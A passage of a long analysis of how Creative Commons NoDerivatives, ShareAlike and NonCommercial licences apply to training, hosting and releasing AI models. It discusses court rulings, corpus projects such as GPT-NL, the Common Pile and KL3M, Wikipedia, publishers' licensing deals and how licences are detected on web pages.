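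Mistakes in the memorised text probably don't make it an adaptation either. If a model reproduces a paragraph with three wrong words, nobody has added anything creative, so the result is a poor copy and not a new protected work. But if the model had memorised an unauthorised French translation of the paper that someone had posted, the weights would contain an adaptation that the developer could not share under the licence.

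Memorisation gives owners of ND-licensed text a weaker claim than it gives GEMA, because GEMA's members had not given OpenAI permission to copy their lyrics, whereas a BY-ND licence already lets anyone copy and distribute a paper unchanged. The ND restriction prevents the release of a model only if the weights are an adaptation of the text, which is harder to argue than that they are a copy.

### What versions 3.0 and 4.0 allow

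The version of the licence matters if a court decides that weights are an adaptation. CC BY-ND 4.0 allows people to make adaptations but not to share them. CC BY-ND 3.0 permits modifications that are technically necessary to use the work in other media and formats, but "otherwise you have no rights to make Adaptations". Version 3.0 therefore restricts making an adaptation, even if it is never shared.

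Developers of models for smaller languages sometimes translate English text to get enough training material, as GPT-NL's builders did with video transcripts. A translation is a clear example of an adaptation. Under BY-ND 4.0, a developer could translate a paper into Dutch and train on the translation, but could not publish the translation in a dataset. BY-ND 3.0 does not allow even the private translation, so the developer would need a copyright exception.

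Version 3.0 also defines an adaptation differently. It includes any form in which someone recasts or transforms a work, "including in any form recognizably derived from the original". This sounds broader than the 4.0 definition, and an owner could argue that training recasts the text. But an adaptation under version 3.0 must still be a "work", and the weights resemble no particular essay, which makes it harder to call them "recognizably derived" from one. Version 3.0 is therefore riskier mainly because of what it forbids, not because it makes weights more likely to be an adaptation.

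Older papers are more likely to carry version 3.0, and national editions of that version may be worded differently. PubMed Central's list of licences in its commercial group doesn't distinguish between versions, so a developer who wants to rely on the 4.0 wording has to check each article's version.

### Releasing, hosting or keeping a model

For a BY-ND 4.0 text, the next issue is whether the developer shares the weights. The table applies only if no copyright exception covers the use.

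| What the developer does with the model | BY-ND 4.0, if weights are an adaptation | BY-ND 3.0, if weights are an adaptation | Either version, if they are not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps it in-house | Allowed | Not allowed | Allowed |
| Sells access to a hosted model | Disputed | Not allowed | Allowed |
| Releases the weights | Not allowed | Not allowed | Allowed, with credit for memorised passages |

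Releasing weights for anyone to download is the clearest case of sharing. The 4.0 definition of sharing lists distribution and importation as examples. Smith held that Stability's offer of the weights for download, and the downloads that followed in the UK, amounted to importation. She separately ruled that the weights were not an infringing copy, but that ruling would not help a developer whose weights were an adaptation.

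A hosted model is harder to classify because its users never receive the weights. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) notes that the web version of Stable Diffusion runs on servers outside the UK, so its weights are neither imported into the UK nor distributed there. The firm says this version would presumably not infringe even if Getty won its appeal, which would give Stability a way around the ruling. On that view, a developer could sell access to a model trained on ND text without sharing the model itself.

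The Munich court's Suno ruling supports the opposite view. According to The Freelance, the court found that Suno communicated the songs to the public by offering the model, apart from any songs that appeared in its outputs. The 4.0 licences define sharing to include communication to the public where that requires permission. If other courts follow Munich, hosting a model would count as sharing any protected works its weights contain. A hosted model could then have a different status in Germany than in the UK under the same licence.

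A company that keeps a model for its own staff has the strongest position under version 4.0. For example, a drug manufacturer could train a model on BY-ND 4.0 papers and let its chemists use it to search for side effects. The company has a commercial purpose, which BY-ND allows, and it provides nothing to the public. The permission does not automatically cover a later release, so if the manufacturer decided to sell the model, it would need to know which ND papers it had used in training. Giving the weights to a single business partner is riskier than internal use but less risky than a public release, because one partner may not be "the public".

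Outputs need a separate check, because a developer who keeps a model's weights private can still share text through a hosted service. If a user asks a chatbot for a French translation of an ND paper and gets one, the service may have shared an adaptation. Leaving the paper out of the training corpus would not prevent this, because the user can paste it in or the chatbot can retrieve it from the web. A developer concerned about ND outputs therefore has to control what the product does with pasted or retrieved text, as well as what the model is trained on.

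### Commercial use allowed, always excluded

PubMed Central lists BY-ND under "Commercial use allowed", while KL3M's protocol lists it as "Always Excluded". Both can be right, because PubMed Central considers only whether a company may reuse an article, while training projects also consider whether they may adapt it and whether training counts as adaptation.

The projects have different reasons for excluding ND text. GPT-NL excludes it because a trained model might be a derivative work. Kandpal and colleagues follow the Open Definition, which would keep ND text out of the Common Pile even if courts decided that model weights are not adaptations, because the project publishes text for others to reuse and edit. Bommarito and colleagues argue that complying with ND is technically infeasible for KL3M because language models learn patterns from their training data and generate new text.

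KL3M's reason is the least convincing. Learning patterns from a paper and writing new sentences do not by themselves modify the paper's expression. Bommarito and colleagues also say that ND licences prohibit creating derivative works, which is true of version 3.0 but not 4.0. Their rule makes more sense as a precaution, since they want to avoid arguments that a judge would have to settle.

Creative Commons cautiously advises leaving ND text out of training data, but its legal analysis ties the ND restriction to public sharing, so both sides can cite it. That analysis fits the 4.0 text well but doesn't account for the narrower permission in version 3.0.

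For a commercial developer, the reading of the ND restriction often affects fairly little text. Some large publishers, including Elsevier, let authors choose between CC BY and CC BY-NC-ND, and the NC condition already keeps papers under the second licence out of a commercial corpus. The reading of ND matters only for papers under plain CC BY-ND. A company training an in-house model has good grounds for using those papers if they are under version 4.0, but a developer that plans to release its weights would be taking an unsettled legal risk for a fairly small addition to its corpus.

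## Why do developers disagree about ShareAlike text such as Wikipedia?

Anyone may share an adaptation of a ShareAlike article if they license it the same way, whereas nobody may share adaptations of NoDerivatives text. If a court held that a language model is an adaptation of its training text, a company could still release a model trained on ShareAlike articles, but only under the same licence. Its customers could then give the model away, which a company that sells a closed model cannot accept.

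Developers also give up more by leaving out ShareAlike text than by leaving out BY-ND papers, because ShareAlike text includes Wikipedia. Wikipedia has more than 65 million articles in over 300 languages, all under CC BY-SA 4.0, according to Techdirt's *Wikipedia Grapples With New Challenges From AI*. It supplied 3 per cent of the training data for OpenAI's GPT-3, according to the draft book *Commons Captured* (2026). Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, also uses CC BY-SA, and its threads are useful for teaching models to follow a conversation.

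### What ShareAlike requires

Anyone who shares an adaptation of a BY-SA text must release it under the same or a compatible licence and include that licence or a link to it. They may not add terms or technical locks that restrict what the licence allows.

Suppose someone translates the historian's canal article into French and sells it as a booklet. The licence allows the sale, but any customer may scan the booklet and post it online for free. Republishing the article unchanged is not an adaptation, but readers still receive it under CC BY-SA, because the licence forbids adding restrictions to the original text.

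### The argument for leaving it out

Bommarito and colleagues exclude BY-SA text because they think ShareAlike would force developers to release any model trained on Wikipedia under the same terms, which they consider incompatible with commercial licensing.

A company that breaks the ShareAlike condition loses its permission to use the text and becomes liable for copyright infringement, but its model does not automatically come under CC BY-SA. An author could seek damages or a court order to stop distribution. The company could then release the model under CC BY-SA, withdraw it or retrain it without the text. Retraining a large model is expensive enough that avoiding the risk still makes sense.

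The GPT-NL team is cautious about ShareAlike text because of how it licenses its model. According to Drabczyk and Tarkowski, it offers the model under a free research licence or a paid commercial one, and needs the commercial fees to fund further development. It also assumes Dutch competition law would not let it put a publicly funded model on the market for free. If the model were released under CC BY-SA, any researcher could pass the weights to a company, which would then have no reason to pay.

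The team did not expect a lawsuit. Drabczyk and Tarkowski report a general assumption that nobody would object to using Wikipedia, and they call its exclusion a "significant downgrade" to the training data.

### The Wikidata substitute

GPT-NL's corpus uses Wikidata, a CC0 database, in place of Wikipedia. Wikidata stores each fact in three parts, such as "Willem-Alexander – noble title – Prince of Orange". Van Oort and colleagues wrote scripts that turned each fact into a Dutch sentence, here "Willem-Alexander heeft de titel Prins van Oranje" (Willem-Alexander has the title Prince of Orange). The sentences were repetitive, so the team paraphrased them with Microsoft's Phi-4 language model. They then removed trivial facts and, for privacy, entries about people who have no Wikipedia page.

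Van Oort and colleagues acknowledge that the result is still worse than human writing. Sentences built from separate facts also lack much of what an encyclopaedia article provides, such as why a town built a canal and what happened to its trade afterwards.

The method is also hard to reconcile with the team's legal reasoning. Bommarito and colleagues say that virtually all model providers have used Wikipedia. If Microsoft used it to train Phi-4, and a model is an adaptation of its training text, Microsoft should not have released Phi-4 under the permissive MIT licence. The Dutch sentences are still probably safe, because they state facts from a CC0 source and need not contain any of Wikipedia's wording.

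### The argument for including it

The Common Pile and the German Commons accept BY-SA text because the licence meets the Open Definition, which allows a ShareAlike condition. This is a good reason to include Wikipedia in a public corpus, but it does not settle what obligations a developer has after training on it.

Kandpal and colleagues collected Stack Exchange threads, the English-language wikis run by the Wikimedia Foundation, and unofficial copies of other wikis. The German Commons has 2.95 billion tokens from Wikipedia articles and 1.22 billion from the pages where editors discuss them. Those discussion pages make up almost a quarter of its documents.

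Both teams publish the text itself, so they have to keep it under CC BY-SA whatever courts decide about models. Gienapp and colleagues label each document with its licence and advise users to check whether the licences are compatible with their plans. They also write that their choice of licences ensures legal compliance for model training, which is too strong a claim while the legal status of models is unsettled.

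### Do open projects face the same risk?

An open project has less to lose than a company with a closed model. If a court held that model weights are an adaptation of the training text, a project that had released its model under CC BY-SA would already have met the ShareAlike condition. A project that had chosen Apache 2.0 or MIT, as the German SOOFI project probably will, would have to change the licence, because both let recipients build closed versions. That would be a much smaller loss than withdrawing a commercial product.

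Companies that build on an open model could be in a worse position. Suppose a firm trains the model further on its own documents and sells the result as a closed product. If the original weights are an adaptation of Wikipedia, the firm's version probably is too, so the firm takes on the risk that the open project could accept.

A corpus that mixes several ShareAlike-style licences creates another difficulty. The German Commons includes text under CC BY-SA, the European Union Public Licence and the Artistic License 2.0. Gienapp and colleagues class all three as copyleft licences, which require people to share adaptations on the same terms. If a model were an adaptation of everything in the corpus, its developer would need a single licence that satisfied all three.

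Open projects are easier to sue, however, because anyone can find a particular Wikipedia article in the Common Pile. An editor who suspects a closed developer of using the article would need either model outputs that point to it or a court order to see the training data.

### Does ShareAlike reach datasets, models and outputs?

Szkalej and Senftleben examined this question in detail, mainly under EU law, in a 2024 study funded by Open Future. They later published a journal version, *Generative AI and Creative Commons Licences* (2024).

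They find that the argument for applying ShareAlike is strongest for published datasets. Publishing a dataset that contains BY-SA articles makes protected works available to the public, so the publisher has to pass the licence on. Whether the cleaned articles are adaptations or only technical changes of format makes little difference, because the licence forbids added restrictions either way.

They also suggest that if a publisher drops the licence terms, developers who train on the dataset may lack the lawful access that the EU's text and data mining exceptions require. That seems too strict, because under section 2(a)(5) everyone who receives the text automatically gets an offer of the licence from its author. The publisher's mistake therefore doesn't necessarily leave developers without permission.

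Szkalej and Senftleben conclude that ShareAlike usually doesn't carry over to a trained model, because the model normally holds only data derived from the text. The exception is a model that has memorised protected passages. The EU's highest court has held that even an 11-word extract may be protected if it reflects the author's creative choices. A judge might also make the developer prove that the model contains no such passages. The study predates the Munich rulings on memorised lyrics, which make this exception more important.

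The EU exceptions cover training but not the model's output. Szkalej and Senftleben expect most outputs to use only ideas, facts or styles, which copyright does not protect. Where an output repeats protected parts of a BY-SA article, they argue that it can be Adapted Material even if nobody has added anything original. The licence defines Adapted Material as "subject to Copyright", and in their view the original author's copyright is enough to meet that definition. This reading is generous, but it matters little for a word-for-word passage, which stays under CC BY-SA either way.

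They think the company that runs a chatbot may share responsibility with the user who typed the prompt. They compare this to an EU case about a media player sold with links to pirated films, in which the court held that the seller was itself communicating the films to the public. The comparison is loose, because the seller deliberately offered access to illegal copies, whereas a chatbot repeats an article only occasionally.

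### Proposals to make ShareAlike bind

Szkalej and Senftleben describe two options for the people who use and maintain Creative Commons licences. One is to keep letting copyright exceptions override the licences, in which case ShareAlike will have little effect on AI. The other is for authors to opt out of the EU's general exception and offer a new licence that permits training if the developer releases the model on ShareAlike terms.

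Under the second option, developers would pass the duty on by contract to companies that build on the model, and those companies would pass it on to users. A chatbot might refuse to answer until the user agreed to share its answers under the same terms. Because the duty would come from a contract, it would apply even if neither the model nor the answer contained any protected wording.

Szkalej and Senftleben acknowledge that the chain of contracts could break at its end. Someone who finds an answer without copyright protection on a website has not agreed to any contract.

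Companies could still make private training copies of Wikipedia's existing text after an opt-out from the EU exception, because CC BY-SA 4.0 permits them and authors cannot revoke that licence. A new licence could restrict only future text, and research organisations could ignore the opt-out.

*The case for contextual copyleft* (Shanklin, Hine and colleagues, 2026) proposes a licence for open-source code that would extend copyleft duties to AI models trained on it. Naming models in the licence would avoid the argument over whether a model is an adaptation of its training data, but it would not help where a copyright exception covers training.

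People who support Wikipedia disagree about whether stricter terms are desirable. Luth, who works for the Swedish Wikimedia association, describes a possible "death spiral" in which people get Wikipedia's information elsewhere, fewer visit the site, and it loses volunteers and donations. Enforcing ShareAlike might help protect Wikipedia, but Luth warns that restricting reuse would also make models worse. Luth also suggests that Wikimedia, public institutions and AI developers work together.

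The writer Molly White argues against restricting open material in the newsletter *Citation Needed*. In White's example, a child who learns from ChatGPT that carbon dioxide traps heat may still have learned it thanks to a Wikipedia editor. White would object only to uses that threaten open access.

### Who could enforce it?

None of the rulings on AI training described above enforced a ShareAlike condition against a model developer. Bommarito and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no model provider that complied with such a condition. The Wikimedia Foundation has also complained about compliance. But according to Luth, it told the US Copyright Office in 2023 that it supports training on Wikipedia and encourages developers to release their models under open licences.

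The Wikimedia Foundation cannot sue for infringement of articles whose copyright belongs to the editors, or waive ShareAlike on their behalf. The new AI licensing deals reported in Associated Press' *Wikipedia unveils new AI licensing deals as it marks 25th birthday* (2026) therefore cannot release a company from ShareAlike. But the foundation can sell a service, and Wikimedia Enterprise already offers companies paid access to Wikimedia data in a convenient form.

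An individual editor could sue over their own contributions, but would have to identify their sentences in a text written by many people and show that the model contains or repeats them. An American editor would also have to register the copyright first. Damages might be small, since the editor gave the text away.

US courts enforce conditions on freely licensed works. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a federal appeals court held that the author of free model-railway software could bring a copyright claim against a company that had copied files from it into its own product and ignored the licence's conditions. Such copying is much easier to prove than adaptation through training.

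### One closed model under three readings

Suppose a company trains a model partly on Wikipedia, keeps the weights on its own servers and sells subscriptions to a chatbot. Its duties under the licence depend on whether a copyright exception covers training and, if none does, on whether the model is an adaptation of Wikipedia's text.

| Reading | Training copies | Weights | Answers that repeat Wikipedia's wording |
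|---|---|---|---|
| An exception covers training | No duty | No ShareAlike duty; memorised passages may need credit | Credit the authors, keep the text under CC BY-SA |
| No exception applies, and the model is not an adaptation | Licence allows them; no duty while private | No ShareAlike duty; memorised passages may need credit | Same |
| No exception applies, and the model is an adaptation | Licence allows them; no duty while private | CC BY-SA if the company shares the weights | Same |

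If a copyright exception covers training, the company does not need the licence to copy the text. The model cannot be Adapted Material either, because that term covers only changes that require the owner's permission. Szkalej and Senftleben point out that the need for permission can vary by country, so the same weights might be Adapted Material in one country but not in another. If a court treats memorised passages as copies outside the exception, the company may have to credit their authors.

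If no exception applies but the model is not an adaptation, the company needs the licence to copy Wikipedia, and the licence allows commercial copying. ShareAlike does not apply to the model, so the company can keep it closed. The argument for excluding Wikipedia therefore depends on the model being an adaptation, as well as on no exception applying.

If the model is an adaptation, a company that shares it must license it under CC BY-SA. As with ND text, it is disputed whether selling access to a hosted model counts as sharing. If a court decided that it did, the company could fix the breach within the licence's 30-day period by licensing the model under CC BY-SA or taking it offline.

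When an answer repeats a ShareAlike passage, the company has the same duties under all three readings, unless an exception such as quotation applies. It must credit the authors, name the licence and leave users free to reuse the passage. If its terms ban using the chatbot's answers to train competing models, for instance, it could not apply that ban to a paragraph copied from Wikipedia. The company has none of these duties when an answer gives the canal's opening date in new words, even if the model itself is an adaptation.

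## What does NonCommercial rule out, and who counts as commercial?

Unlike Wikipedia's licence, a NonCommercial (NC) licence does not allow commercial use, so a company that trains a chatbot on NC text needs a copyright exception from the first download onwards. The corpus builders compared above therefore all exclude NC text, or appear to. It is less clear who else the restriction affects, because universities, charities and company laboratories also train models, and some of them have nothing to sell.

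### The purpose of the use

Under the 4.0 licences, a use is NonCommercial if it is "not primarily intended for or directed towards" commercial advantage or payment. Creative Commons' *NonCommercial interpretation* explains that the definition includes "primarily" because no activity is completely cut off from commerce. A charity that reprints an NC leaflet may hope for donations, but only its main reason for reprinting it counts.

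Older versions have the same definition, but with "private" before "monetary compensation". Creative Commons dropped the word in version 4.0 and says this did not change the meaning. A developer therefore doesn't have to check an article's licence version to learn what "commercial" means, though it does to learn what a NoDerivatives (ND) licence allows.

The definition of NonCommercial depends on the use, not the kind of user. Under guidelines that Creative Commons (2006) proposed, the first test was whether the user was an "allowable NC user", such as an individual. Creative Commons now holds that the licence does not automatically allow or exclude any class of user. A company may copy an NC article for a non-commercial purpose, while a university that copies one to build a product for sale infringes copyright unless an exception applies. Creative Commons concedes that nonprofits can probably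 do more with NC works than companies can.

Courts have rarely had to interpret "NonCommercial", and Creative Commons believes that owners and users seldom disagree about it. Two US appeals courts ruled on it in lawsuits brought by Great Minds, a nonprofit that publishes a mathematics curriculum under BY-NC-SA 4.0. School districts had paid FedEx Office and Office Depot to photocopy the material, and Great Minds argued that the shops were making commercial use of it. The courts ruled for FedEx in 2018 and Office Depot in 2019, because the schools' use was non-commercial and the licence did not stop them from paying someone else to do the copying. By the same reasoning, a university could rent a cloud company's computers to train a research model on NC text. This reasoning would not cover a company that trains its own model and sells it to schools, because that company would be copying for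 itself.

A German appeals court considered the meaning of NonCommercial in 2014, after the public broadcaster Deutschlandradio used a photograph with an NC licence on its website. A lower court in Cologne had treated everything beyond private use as commercial, but the appeals court found the term unclear, interpreted it against the photographer, and accepted that a free page without advertising was not commercial. Deutschlandradio still lost, because it had cropped out the photographer's name. Neither the American nor the German courts had to consider a use as indirect as training a model.

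### Why NC excludes a text at the first copy

The NonCommercial (NC) restriction covers private copies too, so a developer can't wait until it shares a corpus or model to comply. It can meet the other Creative Commons conditions at that stage, by adding credits before it publishes a corpus, releasing a model under CC BY-SA, or keeping a model trained on BY-ND 4.0 papers in-house.

While drafting version 4.0, Creative Commons moved the NC restriction from the licence conditions to the grant of rights, which it called the more appropriate place for a major limitation. A company that copies an NC article for a commercial product is therefore acting without permission, rather than breaking a condition of a permission it had.

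Creative Commons' cautious advice is to keep every stage non-commercial. A developer that follows this advice also can't train a model for research and then sell it.

The NC restriction applies however little NC text a corpus contains. Creative Commons gives the example of a commercially distributed book of essays. The licence forbids including an NC essay in it, even one that fills only a few pages. Corpus builders who want companies to use their data therefore have to remove every NC document. A nonprofit such as the ALEA Institute excludes NC text for the same reason, although its own copying might qualify as non-commercial.

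### A university, a charity, a laboratory and a chatbot

Suppose a university trains a model on BY-NC medical papers to study how doctors describe pain, then puts the weights online for anyone to use. The training probably fits the licence, because its main purpose is research and nobody pays. The release is riskier because the weights might contain memorised passages. The university may share those passages only for non-commercial purposes, and it can't give companies a permission it doesn't have. Releasing the model under Apache 2.0, a software licence that allows commercial use, would mislead companies about those passages. If the weights contain nothing protected, the NC restriction does not apply to the companies.

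The university's plans for its model also matter. Several of the research teams that Drabczyk and Tarkowski interviewed built their models so that businesses could use them. A team with that aim would struggle to call its training non-commercial, even if it never earned any money.

A charity that publishes a free corpus of NC articles for researchers can probably rely on the licence for its own copying. A company that later downloads the corpus to train a product needs its own permission. The company's licence comes from the articles' owners and not from the charity, so the charity's noncommercial purpose doesn't cover the company's use.

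The Hamburg Regional Court separated the two purposes in a similar way in *Kneschke v. LAION* (2024). LAION, a German nonprofit, had copied a photographer's picture while building a free dataset of image links and captions. The court held that Germany's copyright exception for scientific research covered the copying, even though companies could also use the dataset. The court was interpreting a statute, not a Creative Commons licence, but both depend on whether a purpose is commercial. The outcome should be different if a company ordered the corpus or paid for it, since the charity would be copying for the company's advantage.

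An American court may soon consider how far an academic purpose protects a dataset. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Was ImageNet offered illegally* (2026) describes a lawsuit against Stanford University by EVOX Productions, which photographs cars. EVOX alleges that Stanford researchers used its pictures without a licence in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. Stanford replied in March 2026 that it intended ImageNet only for academic research and that this was fair use. The case is unlikely to clarify the NC term because Stanford is relying on fair use.

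A company's laboratory can sometimes use NC text. Its researchers might train a small model on NC articles to measure memorisation, publish the results and delete the model. The company gains some reputation from the paper, but it could fairly argue that its main purpose was to learn something and share it. It could not argue this for a product prototype, even if the product never reached the market. The drug manufacturer that may train an in-house model on BY-ND 4.0 papers to look for side effects cannot do the same with BY-NC papers, because it wants to sell better drugs.

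NVIDIA released NV-Embed-v2 under CC BY-NC. That licence sets out what customers may do with the model, but it does not establish that NVIDIA's own training was non-commercial. A company that gives away a research model and directs commercial customers to a paid service arguably had a commercial reason to train it.

Offering a free version of a chatbot that also has paid tiers does not make its training non-commercial. The company usually runs the free version to attract subscribers or show advertisements, and it may use the same weights for both versions. Creative Commons' *Defining Noncommercial report published* (2009) presents a survey in which American creators and users generally agreed that uses are commercial if they earn money or involve online advertising.

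A harder case would be a charity that offers a chatbot free to schools and charges heavy users enough to pay for its servers. The fees are monetary compensation, but the charity's main purpose is to help schools. In *How commercial is non-commercial* (2015), a post on the copyright blog The 1709 Blog, a reader described the common understanding that the type of use matters more than an institution's funding, even where it charges fees. The charity has a respectable argument, but if it lost, it might have to withdraw the model. Leaving out the NC text would usually be safer than relying on this argument.

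### Research-only datasets in commercial products

The closest lawsuits concern datasets of video links that their makers restricted to research. In *Ted Entertainment Inc. v. Snap* (2026), the owners of several YouTube channels accuse Snap, the company behind Snapchat, of training video generators on HD-VILA-100M, which Microsoft Research Asia published in 2021. The dataset contains only links to about 100 million clips from 3.1 million YouTube videos, so anyone training on it has to download the clips from YouTube. The plaintiffs allege that Snap did so and also used HD-VILA-100M to build its own dataset, Panda-70M, which it released in 2024.

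Microsoft's terms are more specific than a Creative Commons licence. As the plaintiffs quote them, the terms permit "non-commercial research undertaken by or funded via a commercial entity", but prohibit using the data or any results in a commercial offering, or to improve a product or service. A company's researchers can tell from this that they may experiment but may not pass the resulting model to the product team. Under a Creative Commons licence, they would have to infer that restriction from the definition of NonCommercial.

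The plaintiffs allege that Snap got around YouTube's technical barriers to downloading, which section 1201 of the US Copyright Act forbids. They are not suing Snap for breaking those terms, because the terms are Microsoft's and govern the list of clips, which gives the videos' owners no obvious claim. Creators can also bring a section 1201 claim without registering their videos with the Copyright Office, and most have not registered theirs.

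They cite the research-only restriction as evidence that Snap knew it should not train a commercial model on the dataset, and as an implicit acknowledgement that Microsoft had gathered protected videos without permission. The second inference is weak, since Microsoft may have wanted to keep competitors from profiting from its work.

In August 2026 Judge Andre Birotte ruled that Snap must face the lawsuit, according to MediaPost's *Judge Sides Against Snap In Scraping Battle* (2026). The same creators are suing ByteDance, TikTok's owner, and MediaPost's *ByteDance Must Face Suit Over Scraping* (2026) reports that Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley let that case continue in October. She found it plausible that ByteDance had got past at least some of YouTube's protections, according to Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*. Neither judge ruled on whether the companies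 had broken the law.

The group also sued the chip maker Nvidia in November 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Nvidia Faces Class Action Over Scraping YouTube to Train AI*, 2025). Its complaint cites internal messages obtained by the news site 404 Media. In them, some employees asked about the legal risk of using datasets that academics had compiled for research, and managers replied that the highest levels of the company had cleared the use. A non-commercial label can therefore hurt a company in court even when the person who wrote the label isn't suing, because the label makes it harder for the company to claim ignorance.

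### Who can sell the commercial rights in a journal article

A copyright owner who chooses an NC licence can still sell commercial permission separately, which Creative Commons describes as a common reason for choosing one. For a journal article, the seller is often the publisher. If the author's separate publishing agreement gives the publisher an exclusive licence, only the publisher can sell commercial rights, even though the article names the author as the copyright holder.

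Under Elsevier's standard open-access terms, authors keep the copyright but give Elsevier the exclusive right to publish the article and to grant rights to others, including for commercial purposes. This exclusivity matters little under CC BY, because the public licence already lets companies use the article. Under BY-NC-ND, a company that wants permission to train on the article has to get it from Elsevier, and the author has no say.

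Publishers sell AI companies permission to use their content. In 2024 Informa, which owns the academic publisher Taylor & Francis, announced a deal with Microsoft worth more than $10 million in its first year, and Wiley reported $23 million from a single AI licensing project. An author who chooses BY-NC-ND to keep a paper away from AI companies may therefore be enabling the publisher to sell those companies permission to use it.

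ScienceDirect, Elsevier's article website, also carries a notice that reserves the rights to text and data mining and AI training. For open-access articles, the notice refers readers to each article's licence. An NC licence on its own is probably not an opt-out from the EU's general mining exception, so it is unclear whether Elsevier has opted out its BY-NC-ND articles.

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large society of computer scientists, lets authors keep their copyright and grant it a licence to publish, according to its *Publication Rights & Licensing Policy*. Authors can also choose a Creative Commons licence if their institution takes part in ACM's open-access programme or they pay a fee. Creative Commons' *From Signals to Infrastructure* (2026) gives ACM as an example of a publisher that now recommends BY-NC-ND as a means of control, which Creative Commons thinks harms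 collaboration between people. If an author's licence to the publisher is not exclusive, the author can still decide who may train on the paper commercially.

Publishers' hold on these rights also affects how risky an NC article is for a developer who relies on fair use. In May 2026 several large publishers and the novelist Scott Turow sued Meta and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, for allegedly training the Llama models on pirated works. *Major Publishers Challenge AI Training Practices in Landmark Copyright Suit Against Meta* (Batliner, 2026) explains that the case relies heavily on evidence of market harm, which the plaintiffs in *Kadrey v. Meta* failed to provide. If courts accept lost licence fees as harm, an NC article from a publisher that already sells training licences will be riskier to copy than an NC blog post whose author has never sold anything.

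### Choosing NC or ND to keep work out of training

Martin Paul Eve, who works on the Knowledge Commons project at Michigan State University, reports an influx of questions from authors about whether a stricter licence would protect them, according to Library Learning Space (2025). Eve says NC sounds like the perfect tool for this, but doubts that academics will get legal protection against training.

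In May 2025, Creative Commons told authors that a stricter licence is not an effective way to prevent training. It also warned that a stricter licence may block uses they would welcome, such as translation. Its *Guidance on Using CC Licenses in an AI Ecosystem*, published in September 2026, largely kept its general advice that authors should choose the most flexible licence that meets their goals. According to its *CC License Guidance*, the only way to guarantee that a work is not used for AI is not to share it at all.

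The University of Aberdeen's library made a reasonable argument for restriction anyway in *Creative Commons Licenses and GenAI* (2024), advising authors to assume that copyright covers training. If copyright doesn't cover training, the choice of licence makes no difference to AI companies, and if it does, NC would probably keep out companies such as Microsoft and Google. The library thought that CC BY offered little protection.

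This is not decisive, because restrictive licences also block useful reuse. The library itself warned that ND could stop another scientist from reusing part of a protocol, and NC keeps text out of Wikipedia and some teaching materials. Some authors have no choice, because funders such as the Wellcome Trust and UK Research and Innovation generally require CC BY. A stricter licence also doesn't protect papers already published under CC BY, because the author cannot withdraw the earlier permission.

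An author who chooses NC to resist the largest AI companies may mainly deprive small, careful projects of good scientific text. The teams behind the Common Pile, GPT-NL and KL3M check licences and leave NC text out, while a company that relies on fair use has less reason to check.

NC has some legal effect, so "not effective" is slightly too strong. It should bind a company that trains a commercial model in the UK, it supports a claim for lost licence fees in the United States, and it matters in the EU if the author has also validly opted out of text and data mining. This protection is unreliable and varies by country, and authors have to weigh it against the certainty that NC will reduce reuse by people.

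### CC Signals

Creative Commons has been looking for a way for owners to set terms for AI without changing the licences. It published a first version, CC Signals, in June 2025. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), an owner could attach up to two of four requests to a work. One was for credit, which at a minimum meant citing the training dataset. Two were for money or other support from the AI developer, one for the creator and the other for the wider community that the developer benefits from. The fourth was that only open-source models use the work. Compliance with the requests depended on developers' goodwill.

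In April 2026 Creative Commons conceded that this was not enough. Its *Update on CC Signals* reports that the community responded directly and consistently that preferences without enforcement do not shift power. It also explains why Creative Commons did not write the missing terms into a new version of the licences. The licences cover only copyright and similar rights, and people rely on them because nobody may add restrictions to them. Licence users also disagree about any control over uses outside copyright, which some regard as a betrayal of open sharing and others as essential.

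Creative Commons set out its revised programme in May 2026, in three parts. The first is advice for people choosing a licence. The second makes credit a requirement instead of a preference, starting with products that retrieve documents to answer a question and so can identify their sources. The third is a legal tool that libraries, archives and other keepers of large collections could use to set terms for access. Companies that download in bulk might face more conditions, and public-interest uses would be exempt. Creative Commons is also proposing wording for machine-readable opt-outs to the IETF, which sets technical standards for the internet.

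The access tool would have more force than the 2025 requests, because Creative Commons wants its terms to be legally enforceable. But terms of access normally bind only those who accept them, so a developer who finds the same texts in a web archive could avoid the terms. The tool is also meant for collections, so it does little for the historian with one canal article on a personal website.

The opt-outs could help individual authors more. An article in ERCIM News suggests that the EU's AI Act could make preference signals binding far beyond Europe. That would probably require courts to accept a signal as a valid reservation of rights under the EU's text and data mining exception, which is harder to do for a request for credit or payment than for a plain refusal. In November 2026 Creative Commons was still inviting keepers of open collections to be the first to test the new tools.

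## How is the licence of a web page or paper found, and how often is it wrong?

A rule against NonCommercial or ShareAlike text works only if the developer can tell which texts have those licences. There is no register of Creative Commons works. Owners put a licence notice next to the text, and there are too many pages for people to read, so developers search for the notices with software. The software is often wrong about what a notice covers. Kandpal and colleagues manually checked the 1,000 largest websites where their search had found an open licence, and they rejected 463.

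Scientific papers usually have a licence field in a database, which is easier to read than a web page. But the field may describe a different copy of the paper, or someone other than the owner may have filled it in.

### Searching pages for a licence link

People who license a web page usually add a badge or a line of text that links to the licence on the Creative Commons website. The address of each licence contains its abbreviation and version number, so a program can tell CC BY 4.0 from CC BY-NC 3.0 from the link alone.

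In *C4Corpus*, Habernal, Zayed and Gurevych (2016) applied this method to the roughly 2 billion records in the November 2015 snapshot of Common Crawl, the public web archive. They searched the code of each page with a *regular expression*, a pattern that matches any text of a given form. They put each page with a licence link into one of seven categories, one for CC0 and one for each of the six licences, and labelled a page "undetermined" if it linked to several different licences. They stripped menus and footers only after this step, which is the right order because the licence is often in the footer. They then identified the language of each page and removed near-duplicates, leaving 12 million pages in 53 languages.

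Habernal and colleagues tested the licence search on 100 English pages that they had labelled by hand. It found every licensed page, and 97.97 per cent of the pages it flagged had a Creative Commons licence. These figures imply that 97 of the 100 pages were licensed and that the search wrongly flagged two of the other three. The test therefore included only three pages on which the search could have wrongly found a licence.

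The sample came from a crawl that Habernal and colleagues had started from sites linking to Creative Commons licences, so pages that state a licence without linking to it had little chance of entering the test. This makes the perfect detection rate less impressive too. The test also checked only whether a page had any Creative Commons licence, not which one, so a program that confused CC BY with CC BY-NC would have passed. That is the distinction a commercial developer most needs. Habernal and colleagues do not guarantee the labels and tell users to check the original page.

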